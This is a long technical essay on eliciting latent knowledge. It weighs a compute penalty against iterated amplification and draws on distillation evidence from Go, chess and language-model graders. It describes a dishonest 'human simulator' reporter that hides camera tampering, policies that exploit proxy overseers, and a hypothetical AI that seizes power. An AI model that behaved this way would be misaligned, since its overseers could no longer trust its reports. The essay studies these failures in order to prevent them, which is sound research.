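The reply also argued that developers could accept "giant ratios" between the overseer's compute and the model's, because they wouldn't need many high-quality examples to rule out the bad reporters. Suppose the predictor trains on a billion videos, and developers are willing to use another 10% of its training compute on the overseer. If the reporter needs 10,000 labels, each one can take as much compute as training on 10,000 videos. The overseer could consult many AI helpers for every question without making the method uncompetitive.

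The ratio depends heavily on the number of labels, though. If the reporter needs ten million labels, each can take only as much compute as training on ten videos. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the reporter may need a lot of data, because the hardest cases are those in which the honest reporter is complicated compared with the predictor. The ratio may therefore have to be much smaller in these cases, even though they are where developers most need it to be large.

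A very large ratio also measures only the overseer's work, so it discourages simulation to the extent that the simulator has to do a similar amount.

### Finding questions that are hard enough

The penalty applies only to the computation a reporter does on its training questions. If those questions involve easy reasoning, the human simulator will need little computation, however capable the overseer is. That amount will stay roughly fixed as the predictor grows, so a large enough predictor will again make the translator slower than the simulator.

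Hard questions are easy to find, but most of them don't give the direct translator an advantage over a human simulator. Suppose the operator writes a message, encrypts it and then asks the reporter what it said. The operator can easily label the example, while an observer with the same abilities might need an astronomically long time to recover the message. A human simulator would therefore fail, but so would the direct translator, because the predictor can't recover the message either and the translator has nothing to look up.

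The overseer must be able to label a useful question reliably, and the predictor must have already solved it while making its forecast, but answering it must take the simulator a lot of work. The software flaws come closer to meeting these conditions than the encrypted message does, because a predictor that misses the flaw will probably forecast the wrong video.

Even then, an overseer that is slow to simulate discourages simulation only if translation is the most effective way to save time. A human simulator could instead check the most common flaws first and stop when it finds one. If that makes the simulator fast enough, the model need not switch to translation during training.

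Christiano and colleagues recommended examples that demand as much computation as possible from a bad reporter but are easy given knowledge of what really happened. They had no general recipe for these examples and would have relied on highly skilled people to devise them case by case. They still found this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones, because they could not rule out a clever dataset that gives the translator a large enough advantage. They would also have welcomed a reporter that used honest translation only as one step in its reasoning.

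### Charging for the predictor's work

The penalty could also include the computation that the predictor does before the reporter can answer. This seems to favour the translator, which can answer before the video is finished.

Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer "No, the diamond is not there" once the predictor has computed that the robber takes it. The human simulator can answer only after the predictor has computed whether the screen rips, because that determines what a person watching would believe.

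A more careful robber might reverse the order, first arranging for the camera to keep showing the diamond whatever happens, and only then deciding whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor hasn't yet computed whether there will be a theft, but it can already predict that nobody watching will notice one. To finish early, a reporter can answer "Yes, the diamond is there" at this point.

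A penalty on waiting encourages this shortcut. The fastest reporter stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think it is. If that ever saves time on the training questions, training may produce a reporter that looks for undetectable tampering and, on finding it, reports that the diamond will be safe.

### Checking answers against each other

So far, the human simulator has only had to produce a convincing answer to one question at a time. Developers could make this harder by comparing its answers across many situations. Suppose two robberies are almost identical, but the tampering is obvious on one video and invisible on the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only when people could see it is probably a human simulator.

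Some inconsistencies are visible only in the statistics. In the report's example, the SmartVault normally has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Some of its plans repeatedly access one location in memory. People can see this but don't understand why it matters, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1%. The predictor accounts for the fact that this access can corrupt the camera, so it puts the chance of tampering at 49%.

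The diamond therefore looks safe in about 50% of these plans, when people would have expected about 2%. The human simulator has to explain the reassuring videos using human beliefs. People consider a successful defence and successful tampering equally likely, so it attributes about half of the videos to each and almost none to both, because either one is enough to explain a video.

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both, if unrelated | Both, as reported |
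|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | About 0.5% | About 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | About 6% | Under 1% |

The missing overlap is a sign that the reporter has worked backwards from the video. Developers could penalize missing overlap even if they never find out what the memory access does.

To avoid the penalty, a human simulator would have to consider other situations before answering about this one. If developers choose those situations at random, the simulator can't predict which ones to consider, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially. The report compares this to a result in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A weak verifier can check far more claims by questioning two powerful provers who can't communicate than by questioning one. Similarly, police can interview two suspects in separate rooms so that neither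 knows what the other has been asked. With enough checks of this kind, answering honestly might take less computation than keeping false answers consistent.

Christiano and colleagues suspected that some dishonest strategy would always pass the consistency checks. If none did, the checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. But we normally need more than consistency to choose between competing stories. For example, we also prefer simple explanations that have worked before.

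In the memory example, the dishonest strategy would probably take longer to compute than honest translation. The reporter could start with the human simulator's answers and adjust them until the suspicious pattern disappears. But the right adjustments depend on where human expectations are wrong, and finding that out seems to require running the enormous predictor on many different plans.

But a much smaller model might be enough. Suppose the human model has size *N*, the predictor has size 10^12 *N*, and the reporter can use an intermediate model of size 2*N*. If computation is proportional to size, a thousand runs of the intermediate model take 2,000*N*. A translator that uses one millionth of the predictor takes 1,000,000*N*, or 500 times as much.

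It isn't obvious that such a small model would know enough. A reader objected in the discussion that it might understand the memory trick but miss more exotic attacks that only the full predictor understands, so the reporter would fail checks involving them. The reply was that the reporter doesn't need to correct every error. The largest human errors produce the most suspicious patterns, and a slightly better model may well notice those first. Doing a little worse on consistency is also acceptable if it saves the reporter a great deal of computation.

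Developers could respond by giving consistency more weight, but this could backfire. People are sometimes wrong about which events go together, so an honest reporter will sometimes look inconsistent to them. A dishonest reporter can fit its answers to their expectations and may look more consistent than the honest one. Christiano and colleagues had very little idea whether this problem was fatal. They called their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight" and thought it quite possible that some check would give the translator a large computational advantage.

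## Where exactly do the two hopes conflict?

The expense defence assumes that because the overseer does a lot of computation to reach its answers, a model that predicts those answers must do a lot too. Iterated amplification works only where that assumption fails, because the compute needed to run the full tree grows about tenfold with every round, and the model X has to keep predicting the tree's answers without growing much itself.

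If distillation succeeds on a set of questions, a model that needs little compute can give the overseer's answers to them, within some error rate, even if the full tree would have needed a million steps for each one. The million steps are then no reason to think that the overseer is hard to predict on these questions. Christiano and colleagues do not state this conflict in the 2021 report, so it is an inference from what the two methods require.

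The two hopes conflict only on those questions and at that error rate. The same overseer could be easy to predict on questions about transit systems but hard on questions about software flaws. It could also be easy to predict 95% of the time and very hard the rest.

### Low or high compared with what?

Amplification and the expense defence also compare prediction compute with different baselines. Amplification limits how much compute X can use, so X can't be much bigger than the model a less careful developer would deploy. The expense defence requires the human simulator to be slower than the direct translator, which may look at only a small part of the predictor. A simulator could stay within amplification's limit and still be slower than the translator.

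Both hopes can hold at once. Suppose the predictor has 10^13 parts and takes one step per part to run. A translator that reads 0.1% of the parts takes 10^10 steps. A distilled model that takes 10^12 steps is ten times faster than the predictor, so developers can easily run it, but a hundred times slower than the translator.

They may not hold for long as predictors grow. The table compares two ways the distilled model's compute could change.

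| Parts in the predictor | Translator's steps | Distilled model's steps, if they stay flat | Distilled model's steps, if they grow with the predictor |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^13 | 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^12 |
| 10^14 | 10^11 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| 10^15 | 10^12 | 10^12 | 10^14 |
| 10^16 | 10^13 | 10^12 | 10^15 |

If the distilled model's compute stays flat, the translator loses its speed advantage once the predictor has 10^15 parts. If that compute grows with the predictor, the translator stays a hundred times faster. Amplification can still work with that growth, because competing developers' models are growing too, but not if compute grows as fast as the tree.

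So the numbers alone don't make the two hopes contradictory. But the expense defence needs a reason to expect the growing column rather than the flat one. The reason given was that a better overseer does more work, and successful distillation removes that reason. Developers would need another argument that predicting the overseer gets harder as predictors get bigger.

### Predicting copies of yourself

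The tension is easiest to see in Christiano's early proposal, which needed the complex labelling process to take more bits to simulate than the simple one. In a comment on the proposal, Christiano attributed the difference mainly to amplification. Both processes could use the same footage, witnesses and computer records, and the complex one would just make a harder judgement about them. Christiano thought amplification was the only scalable way to add much complexity, because "the ML system can't predict itself very well". To work out what many copies of itself would conclude together, a model has to do something like win a multiplayer game against them.

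In the 2018 method, X has to do almost exactly this, because the overseer it learns from consults several copies of X. If X were bad at predicting such a system, distillation would fail, and the overseer would stop improving after a few rounds.

These positions are easier to reconcile than they look. The early proposal only needed the simulator to have a longer description, by 1,000 bits in the toy example, and amplification only needs X to run quickly. X can't run ten copies of itself in the time it takes to run once, so it has to learn a shortcut, and one that is quick to use but long to describe would meet both requirements. Memorizing the times tables is a shortcut of this kind, since a child who has done it answers faster than one who adds repeatedly but has more to remember.

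A penalty on computation doesn't leave this way out, because it penalizes the reporter for each step and a learned shortcut takes fewer steps. The later version of the expense defence relied more on computation than on description length, and computation is the quantity that amortization is best at reducing.

### What does an expensively overseen model do internally?

A commenter raised a similar puzzle in an older online discussion of how to design rewards for amplification. Christiano's approach there allowed an overseer that uses ten times as much compute as the policy it trains, provided that developers consult it rarely. The commenter asked what such a policy would be doing internally.

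The commenter expected a policy trained on a simple reward to learn the reward function accurately and search for actions that score well. A policy could not learn an overseer ten times its own size that accurately, so it might instead run "a somewhat accurate model of the overseer" and search for actions that score well under that model. Each candidate action would then take longer to test, and the policy would have fewer artificial neurons left for deciding which candidates to try.

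Suppose, for example, that the policy has 1,000 steps to make a decision. It can check 1,000 actions against a simple reward if each check takes one step, but only 20 against the rough model if each check takes 50. The commenter was worried about competitiveness, since a policy trained by an expensive overseer might perform worse than one trained on a simple reward.

Nobody in the discussion answered the question. The rough model the commenter described is a human simulator that uses less than a tenth of the overseer's compute. If policies learn such models, a large ratio of overseer compute to policy compute gives much less protection than it seems to. But a policy might also learn habits that usually earn approval without representing the overseer. In that case, amplification could get its low-compute model without producing a simulator.

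An overseer's long reasoning includes a search for problems and has blind spots that the search never reaches. The worst outcome for the expense defence would be a rough model that skips most of the search but keeps the blind spots, because it would be quick and still make the mistakes that matter. Training would penalize it only on questions where the skipped reasoning changes the answer.

### An overseer borrowed from amplification

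The expense defence relies on amplification to produce its expensive overseer, so it can't avoid this problem by dropping amplification. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that amplification, or a related method such as debate between AI systems, would produce capable and honest helpers. Christiano had looked for ways such methods could fail, and had come to think that the most severe difficulties would remain even if the helpers worked.

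The main concern was that human-style science might fall behind gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's settings during training. Gradient descent keeps changes that improve the model's predictions, whether or not anyone understands them.

Suppose the SmartVault's predictor has learned a fact about transistors that no person knows, and a plan uses it to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look innocent. The helpers might eventually discover the fact, but perhaps not within a competitive budget. If they don't, the human simulator reasons as well as it can from the best understanding that people and helpers reached. Its answers to the training questions all appear correct, but it misses the transistor attack.

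This is an argument that science *might* fall behind, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that someone could still show that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can. They also considered using gradient descent to search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the best picture for making predictions may not include diamonds or robbers, so people couldn't use it to label anything they care about.

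One participant raised this worry before the report, in the discussion of reward design. They pointed out that gradient descent gives an agent many ways of reasoning about the world, and asked how anyone could guarantee that the overseer's explicit methods would capture all of them.

If science does fall behind, the expense defence becomes more important, because better labels will no longer expose the human simulator. But the compute that helpers use to extend human understanding is mostly needed only once, and a simulator can start from the finished understanding. Similarly, decades of research on a disease may lead to a five-minute test, and anyone who wants to predict the test's result can ignore the research. The penalty therefore applies only to the reasoning that the overseer has to repeat for each new question.

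### What amplification lends the simulator

Amplification also trains models that a human simulator could use. The 2018 method trains H′ to predict the expert's individual steps and X to predict the final answer. Developers may therefore already have a fast model of what the amplified overseer would say when they start training a reporter. A reporter that could pass X the forecast video would need to do little simulation itself.

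Keeping these models separate from the reporter would be difficult. The helpers would probably share parameters with the predictor, since training many separate helpers would take much longer, and the reporter is attached to the same predictor. Christiano and colleagues also thought that if developers trained the reporter and predictor together, the reporter would almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of people.

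They nevertheless treated reuse as a side issue. They argued that a reporter could learn to model people by itself, so a method that only blocked reuse would not be enough, and that the two kinds of simulator behave alike in most other respects. This is a sensible way to choose what to work on when the overseer is an unaided person, but it is less convincing when the overseer is a large tree and the defence is a penalty on compute.

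The reason is that developers can use a very expensive overseer only if they need few labels, perhaps 10,000. A reporter trained from scratch may not be able to learn a good shortcut for a million-step process from so few examples, which would help the expense defence. But X may have trained on many millions of answers, and a reporter that borrows X's shortcut doesn't have to learn its own. The scarcity of labels therefore protects much better against a simulator built from scratch than against one borrowed from X.

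Developers could try to limit the borrowing. Christiano and colleagues suggested training some reporters on data that the predictor has never seen, so that the predictor can't reliably estimate what its human evaluators can do. This would make the overseer harder to predict without increasing the compute needed to run it. Withholding data from X in the same way might also make distillation harder.

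The report's long-term plan needs the overseer to be predictable too. Its example is an AI called Cakey, which learns to bake delicious cakes and eventually seizes power to force people to give every cake top marks. To get Cakey's skills safely, developers would:

1. search for instructions that let a person with AI helpers bake equally good cakes;
2. use a solution to eliciting latent knowledge to connect whatever these instructions contain to things people care about, such as whether anybody is alive;
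3. have the person and helpers score possible futures, using that connection;
4. distil the scores into a reward model, and train a new AI on it.

The fourth step works only if a low-compute model can predict an amplified person's scores. The expense defence, if used in the second step, works only if simulating an amplified person takes a lot of compute. The plan isn't contradictory, because the expense defence was only one candidate for the second step and the two steps involve different questions. But anyone who used that defence would have to explain why the same kind of overseer takes a lot of compute to simulate when it labels facts but little to predict when it scores futures.

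### Who has to prove what

The rules of the research make it harder to defend a proposal on the grounds that its overseer takes too much computation to simulate. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game in which a builder proposes a way of training and a breaker describes a plausible, though not necessarily likely, situation where it would fail. The builder can win by showing that the breaker's story is inconsistent.

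Suppose the builder proposes the expense defence with an amplified overseer, and the breaker replies that the reporter might learn a quick way to predict that overseer. The builder can't easily call this implausible, because amplification already relied on X learning a quick way to predict it. The builder has to argue, more narrowly, that X's shortcut is no use to a reporter or that it doesn't extend to the reporter's training questions.

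Alignment Research Center applied much the same standard when it judged 197 proposals for a prize in the months after the report. Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever two videos look the same. But the simulator can use the predictor's state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories a person would find believable. Its answers then vary without being any more honest. This trick takes little compute if the simulator is "much simpler and faster" than the translator. The judges had already listed that possibility as a counterexample, so they gave the best of these proposals only an honourable mention.

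The Alignment Research Center was less sure about proposals to compress the predictor's state so that it could still be used to answer questions but not to work out what a person would believe. The most obvious way to cheat requires listing every possible world, which may take far too much computation. The Center expected that the best compressor in practice would use something like honest translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others. A reporter under a computation penalty could also mix the two, and it would then be hard to say that either hope was simply right.

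### Answers and mistakes

When the overseer is correct, a model can predict its answer just by knowing the truth. So it isn't quite right to treat a model that predicts the overseer's answers as a human simulator, as the argument for a conflict has done so far.

Suppose an overseer answers 1,000 questions and gets 990 right. A model that always gives the true answer will agree with it 99% of the time without representing the overseer. If developers accept 1% disagreement, they will count this as successful distillation, and they should welcome the ten disagreements because the model is right in each. If they accept only 0.1%, the model can disagree just once, so it has to predict at least nine of the overseer's ten mistakes. The overseer's prediction compute could therefore be low at 1% disagreement and very high at 0.1%.

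The two hopes contradict each other only if a model that can predict the overseer's answers with little compute can also predict the overseer's mistakes with little compute. The case for amplification doesn't require this. Amplification would work better if X learned the overseer's correct answers but not its mistakes.

Whether it is true probably depends on where the mistakes come from. Suppose a bookkeeper adds long columns of figures by hand. A calculator can predict nearly all of the totals almost instantly. If the bookkeeper slips when tired or distracted, predicting the errors could require watching the bookkeeper all day. But if the bookkeeper always misreads a handwritten 7 as a 1, a calculator with one extra rule will predict the errors too.

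Observers of the SmartVault can make both sorts of mistake. An observer who happens not to think of the camera flaw the operator used is like the distracted bookkeeper. An observer who can't see a screen that goes up between two frames is like the one who misreads every 7, because anyone who knows how the camera works can predict the mistake. Unfortunately, the second example is closer to what the reporter is supposed to catch. An overseer that reasons more may make fewer slips, but its remaining blind spots could still be easy to predict.

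The reporter's training questions make this harder to test, because developers try to choose questions that the overseer gets right, so the labels may contain no mistakes to predict. The penalty's effect then depends on how much compute a reporter uses on those questions if its method will later lead it to repeat the overseer's mistakes. One such reporter could look up the truth in the predictor and then check whether the overseer would have noticed it. This takes more compute than plain translation, so a penalty would discourage it, unless some of the labels are wrong and the extra check helps the reporter match them enough to outweigh the penalty.

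Christiano's early proposal included a standard for labels that fits this distinction well. Labels could contain errors, but none that the model could identify. Suppose a person glances around a room and misses a hidden chair, and people who later study the video miss it too. If the model hasn't detected the chair either, the wrong label does no harm, because it doesn't favour a model that predicts what people will say over one that tells the truth. Christiano's earlier essay on reward design set a similar standard for expensive overseers, whose judgements should match what people want as far as the agent can detect.

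Both standards allow the overseer's answers to be easy to predict, as long as its mistakes are not. But a predictor that knows more than the overseer is well placed to foresee those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues hoped to use this by training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, so that people would keep only the labels they were still sure of. They expected such criticism to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict events, human judgements and the truth. However, an AI with those three abilities already has most of what it needs to be a human simulator.

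## How much expensive reasoning can a cheap model predict?

How much compute it takes to predict an overseer is partly an empirical question, and board games provide some of the clearest measurements. Researchers can turn off the search in a program that searches through future moves and measure how much playing strength remains.

### Board games without search

The Go program AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) works much like iterated amplification. Its network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations and usually finds better moves than the network's first choice. Training pushes the network towards the moves the search preferred, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

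Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained one version of their Go program for about 40 days on 29 million games against itself. They compared the full program, which searched for five seconds per move, with its network alone, which played the move it rated most likely. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the full program scored 5,185 and the network alone scored 3,055. Taken literally, this gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

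The network had still learned a lot from search. On its own, it nearly matched AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015, which scored 3,144 in the same comparison with its search running on 176 graphics processors. The network also stayed the same size throughout training while the search it learned from became stronger, which is what iterated amplification needs from X. But iterated amplification deploys the distilled model without its overseer, and a Go network deployed without search would lose nearly every game to the full program.

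Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested distillation more directly in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took positions from 10 million online chess games and ran Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, for 50 milliseconds on each legal move to estimate the chance of winning after it. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would take about 24 years to compute one after another. They then trained transformers to predict each estimate from the position and the move alone.

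The largest transformer had 270 million parameters. It chose a move by scoring every legal one, without looking further ahead. It played at grandmaster level against people on the chess website Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

The table shows what search adds in each case. The Go and chess ratings use separate scales, so only the gaps are worth comparing, and only roughly.

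| Network without search | Elo | Program with search | Elo | Gap |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,992 | AlphaZero | 2,470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,418 | Leela Chess Zero | 2,858 | 440 |
| 270-million-parameter transformer (chess) | 2,299 | Stockfish 16 | 2,711 | 412 |

A gap of 412 points means that Stockfish would score about 91% against the transformer that learned from it. Increasing the transformer from 9 million to 136 million parameters gained 234 points, or about 60 per doubling, but the next doubling gained only 40. If every further doubling gained another 40, the transformer would have to be more than 1,000 times larger to match Stockfish. This extrapolation is crude and the ratings are noisy, but it suggests how steeply the compute needed for prediction can rise as the acceptable error rate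 falls.

The transformer's Lichess rating was also much lower against other programs (2,299) than against people (2,895). Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the two groups of players are hard to compare. Another possible reason is that programs exploit the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably than people do.

These results show that a network can learn most of what a search finds, but not that running the network takes less compute than searching. Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could replace search at all, and they describe their models as too slow to be practical. Scoring about 30 legal moves takes about 30 passes through the transformer, while Stockfish's own evaluation network is designed to be very fast.

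### Turning written reasoning into direct answers

A language model usually reasons by writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can build on the ones before it. This makes the compute used for reasoning easy to measure, since a model uses far less compute to answer in four tokens than to write two thousand.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried to train a model to answer without writing out its reasoning. They ran a slow method on a set of questions, without using any correct answers, and kept only the questions on which it gave consistent results. They then discarded the reasoning and trained the same model, Llama-2-70B-chat, to give the final answers directly.

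| Task | Direct answers, before | Slow method | Direct answers, after | Tokens, slow method | Tokens, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 | 26 |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 | 50 |
| Ignoring a misleading hint in a question | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 | 56 |
| Judging which of two answers is better | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 | 4 |
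| Grade-school mathematics | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 | 18 |

The judging task is the closest to what an overseer does. The slow judge lists criteria for a good answer, scores each one, and averages the scores. After training, the model agreed with human judges more often than the slow judge had, and it wrote about one five-hundredth as much. Agreement also rose, from 64.5% to 72.4%, on a second set of questions that were less like the training data.

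The fast judge probably improved on the slow judge because of the filter. Language models often favour an answer because of where it appears, so Yu and colleagues ran the slow judge on each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs where it chose the same winner. The fast judge therefore learned from the slow judge's more consistent decisions. The improvement is useful for amplification, which is meant to produce good answers, but it doesn't quite measure how much compute it takes to predict the slow judge. Because the fast judge agrees with people more often than the slow judge does, the two must sometimes disagree, and the results don't show how often.

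Slow reasoning also contributed little to some of the other gains. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers to the last-letter task, after the same kind of filtering, accuracy still rose from 30.0% to 69.5%. The model could already do much of the task, and the training mainly reinforced that ability.

In mathematics, the model was no better at giving direct answers after training than before. It had only 7,461 training questions, and 43% of the answers it learned from were wrong, but these problems don't seem to fully explain the result. On the last-letter task, 200 questions were enough for training to work. The model also reached 87.5% on that task without the filter, when more than half the answers it learned from were probably wrong.

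Other researchers have had more success by removing the written steps gradually. Yu and colleagues note that this helps a great deal but still works less well than writing the steps out. A more recent approach keeps some intermediate steps but represents them as internal vectors instead of words. On the same grade-school problems, it performs about as well as ordinary written reasoning, uses 92% fewer tokens, and runs more than 20 times faster. So even this kind of reasoning can be shortened a lot, as long as the model keeps some of the steps.

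Some written reasoning is also unnecessary. A model can write tens of thousands of tokens for one answer, and the later ones often add little once the answer is effectively settled. An overseer that keeps reasoning past this point uses more compute, but its answer is no harder to predict.

### Answering mathematics problems immediately

Newer models can do a surprising amount of mathematics without writing anything down, even when nobody has trained them specifically to skip the steps. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, solves about 45% of 907 fairly easy competition problems when it has to answer immediately, and 90.6% when it can use up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. It has about an even chance of immediately solving a problem that it estimates would take a strong high-school competitor three or four minutes.

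The model's accuracy rises to about 51% if the prompt includes filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the problem and the answer. Repeating the problem several times helps about as much. The filler carries no information about the problem, but the model does some computation on every token it reads, so extra tokens let it do more computation before it answers. Telling the model that the filler is a distraction makes almost no difference.

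These figures suggest that Llama's failure in 2024 was partly a limit of that model and its training. The problems here are harder than grade-school mathematics, and Opus 4.5 still solves about half as many when it doesn't write out its reasoning as when it does. Stronger models have appeared since, so the figures may understate what a current model can do. A defence that relies on today's models needing to write out a certain kind of reasoning could fail with the next generation.

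### Replacing an expert with a proxy

Game search and mathematics have correct answers, but an overseer often has to judge work that doesn't, such as a research plan. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies how far a smaller model can stand in for an expert on such tasks.

In one setting, Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, learned to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments for AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert read each piece of work, wrote a detailed critique and gave it a score out of 100. The proxy, which started as a copy of the model in training, had to do the same job.

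Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans, but took on the order of 100,000 expert gradings. To use fewer, Ye and Benton trained the policy on the proxy's scores instead. After a while, the policy usually learned to get high proxy scores in ways that the expert didn't rate highly. They then collected new gradings from the expert, updated the proxy and continued training.

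The table shows how much of the improvement from direct training each method achieved, and how many times fewer expert gradings it used.

| How the proxy learns from the expert | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't; it uses the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| A written grading guide, revised during training | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
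| Fine-tuning on a small set of gradings | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on a large set of gradings | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Grading guides saved the most expert time but missed most of the possible improvement. For Haiku, a proxy with a guide did no better than one without. Fine-tuning, which changes the proxy's parameters, worked much better.

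These reductions would substantially lower the compute that oversight adds. For the earlier overseer, which uses ten times as much compute as the policy, collecting 20 times fewer ratings would cut the added compute from 1,000% to 50%, and collecting three times fewer would cut it to about 333%, before counting the proxy's compute. An overhead of 50% might be competitive, but an overseer that uses a thousand times as much compute as the policy would need a much larger reduction in ratings.

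The proxy reduced the need for expert gradings more than it reduced the amount of reasoning. It still wrote out a critique before giving a score, and in some runs Ye and Benton averaged several of its gradings for each piece of work. The study therefore shows that a smaller model can learn to reason like an expert, not that it can predict the expert's verdict without reasoning.

They also trained a proxy to output only a score, which is closer to direct prediction. It used as many examples as the largest fine-tuning run on stories, but none of the written critiques. After every update, the policy learned to exploit this proxy within 200 training steps, and further training then lowered the expert's scores. By contrast, a proxy given the expert's critiques but not the scores did as well as one given both.

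This weakness has two possible explanations. A score contains much less information than a critique, so the proxy may have learned less about why the expert liked a story. Or it may have learned enough but still needed to write out its reasoning to judge unfamiliar stories. The experiment changed both the training signal and whether the proxy wrote out its reasoning, so the results don't show which explanation is right. If the second is right, direct predictions of an overseer's judgments may be accurate on ordinary work and still fail when a model searches for their weak points.

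Even the better proxies needed regular updates. Ye and Benton couldn't recover the full improvement when they restarted training with a proxy built using only the untrained policy's work, but they could with proxies from later rounds, which were built using work from partly trained policies. For the grading prompts, choosing the work on which the proxy's judgments were least certain, or differed most from the expert's, was no better than choosing at random, so Arbital's advice to spend expert attention on the most informative cases didn't help.

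The number of gradings may be the most worrying result for the expense defence. A shortcut was supposed to be hard to learn from few labels, but an 8-billion-parameter model recovered about 80% of the improvement after an initial batch of 3,000 gradings and 1,500 more at each update. It could do this because it knew a lot about stories and criticism before it saw any gradings. A reporter attached to a powerful predictor would also start with a lot of knowledge.

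The study's "expert" is a language model, which may be easier for another language model to imitate than a person would be. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks.

*AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, points out that training a model to imitate a stronger one takes far less compute than the reinforcement learning that gave the stronger one its skills. Redwood is less sure how much compute imitation saves compared with a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The argument mostly concerns models of about the same size, so the saving is in training and not in running the model afterwards. Still, an overseer may be easy to imitate even if its abilities took a lot of compute to develop.

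### How much can a network do in one pass?

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before it. A layer can do a huge number of calculations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many steps the network can take in sequence. If Llama-2-70B answers immediately, for example, no chain of dependent steps can be longer than its 80 layers allow. If it first writes 270 tokens of reasoning, it can feed each one back in and pass through up to 21,600 layers in sequence.

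Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a way to measure how long a chain of reasoning a model can carry out without writing it down. This is one of the few relevant limits that developers can work out before training, from the design of the network, the training method and the way they plan to run the model.

The limit applies to steps that must happen in sequence, so the total amount of reasoning can be a poor guide to how hard an overseer is to distil. The tree in the discussion of iterated amplification has 1,111,111 steps. If the ten subquestions at each point are independent, people can work on all of them at once, and the longest chain has 13 stages, with six rounds of splitting, one of answering and six of combining. But if each subquestion depends on the reply to the previous one, all 1,111,111 steps have to happen in order.

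A network with 80 layers has enough depth for the first tree, although it would need to be extremely wide to carry out every step. It can't carry out the second tree in one pass, so it has to find a shortcut, like the loops in the problem with 64 rooms, and sometimes there may not be one it can use. Suppose the task is to take a number, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed 600-digit number, and repeat this a billion times. Someone who knows the two primes whose product is the 600-digit number can skip almost all of the work. Cryptographers rely on everyone else having to do the squarings one by one.

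Filler tokens let a network do more work in parallel, which can help with arithmetic, but they don't get around this limit because they don't add layers. Written reasoning does get around it, but the network has to run again for every token.

### Overseers that nobody can learn to predict

Some judgements are impossible to predict even though they take almost no compute to make. A *pseudorandom function* takes a secret key and an input, and returns an output that looks random to anyone without the key. Suppose an overseer uses one with a 128-bit key to answer "Yes" or "No" to each question. Each answer takes the overseer a tiny fraction of a second, but a model without the key could train on a billion of these answers and still be right only about half the time on the next one.

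Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do exist, prediction compute can be far higher than running compute, not only far lower.

They also show why it isn't enough for a small model to exist. A network that contained the 128-bit key could reproduce all of the overseer's answers, and the key would take up almost no space in it. But training improves a model by small steps, and a key with most of its bits right gives answers no better than guesses, so training has no practical way to find the key.

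The example rules out a general guarantee that any overseer can be distilled, however much data developers collect. It doesn't show that iterated amplification will fail, because no sensible person judges transit systems this way. It also gives little support to the expense defence because, as with the encrypted message, the direct translator would fail too.

### Good averages can hide hard questions

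A distilled model can match its overseer well on average and still do no better than chance on some questions. Suppose an overseer answers 100,000 yes-or-no questions, and 100 of them depend on a pseudorandom function. A model that gets all the others right and guesses on those 100 will agree with the overseer about 99.95% of the time. Anyone who looks only at the average will conclude that distillation worked, because the failure shows up only when those 100 questions are scored separately.

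This is often acceptable for amplification, depending on what the 100 questions are about. It might even help the expense defence, because its developers choose the reporter's training questions and can look for ones on which shortcuts fail. Measurements so far are mostly averages over games, prompts or exam problems, so they are better evidence for amplification than against the expense defence.

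But opponents can also choose hard questions. A policy in training does something similar when it finds stories that a proxy overrates. A distilled overseer that does well on average might therefore be safe for answering users' questions but unsafe as a reward for another model, which will have thousands of training steps to find the overseer's mistakes.

### Which judgements compress well?

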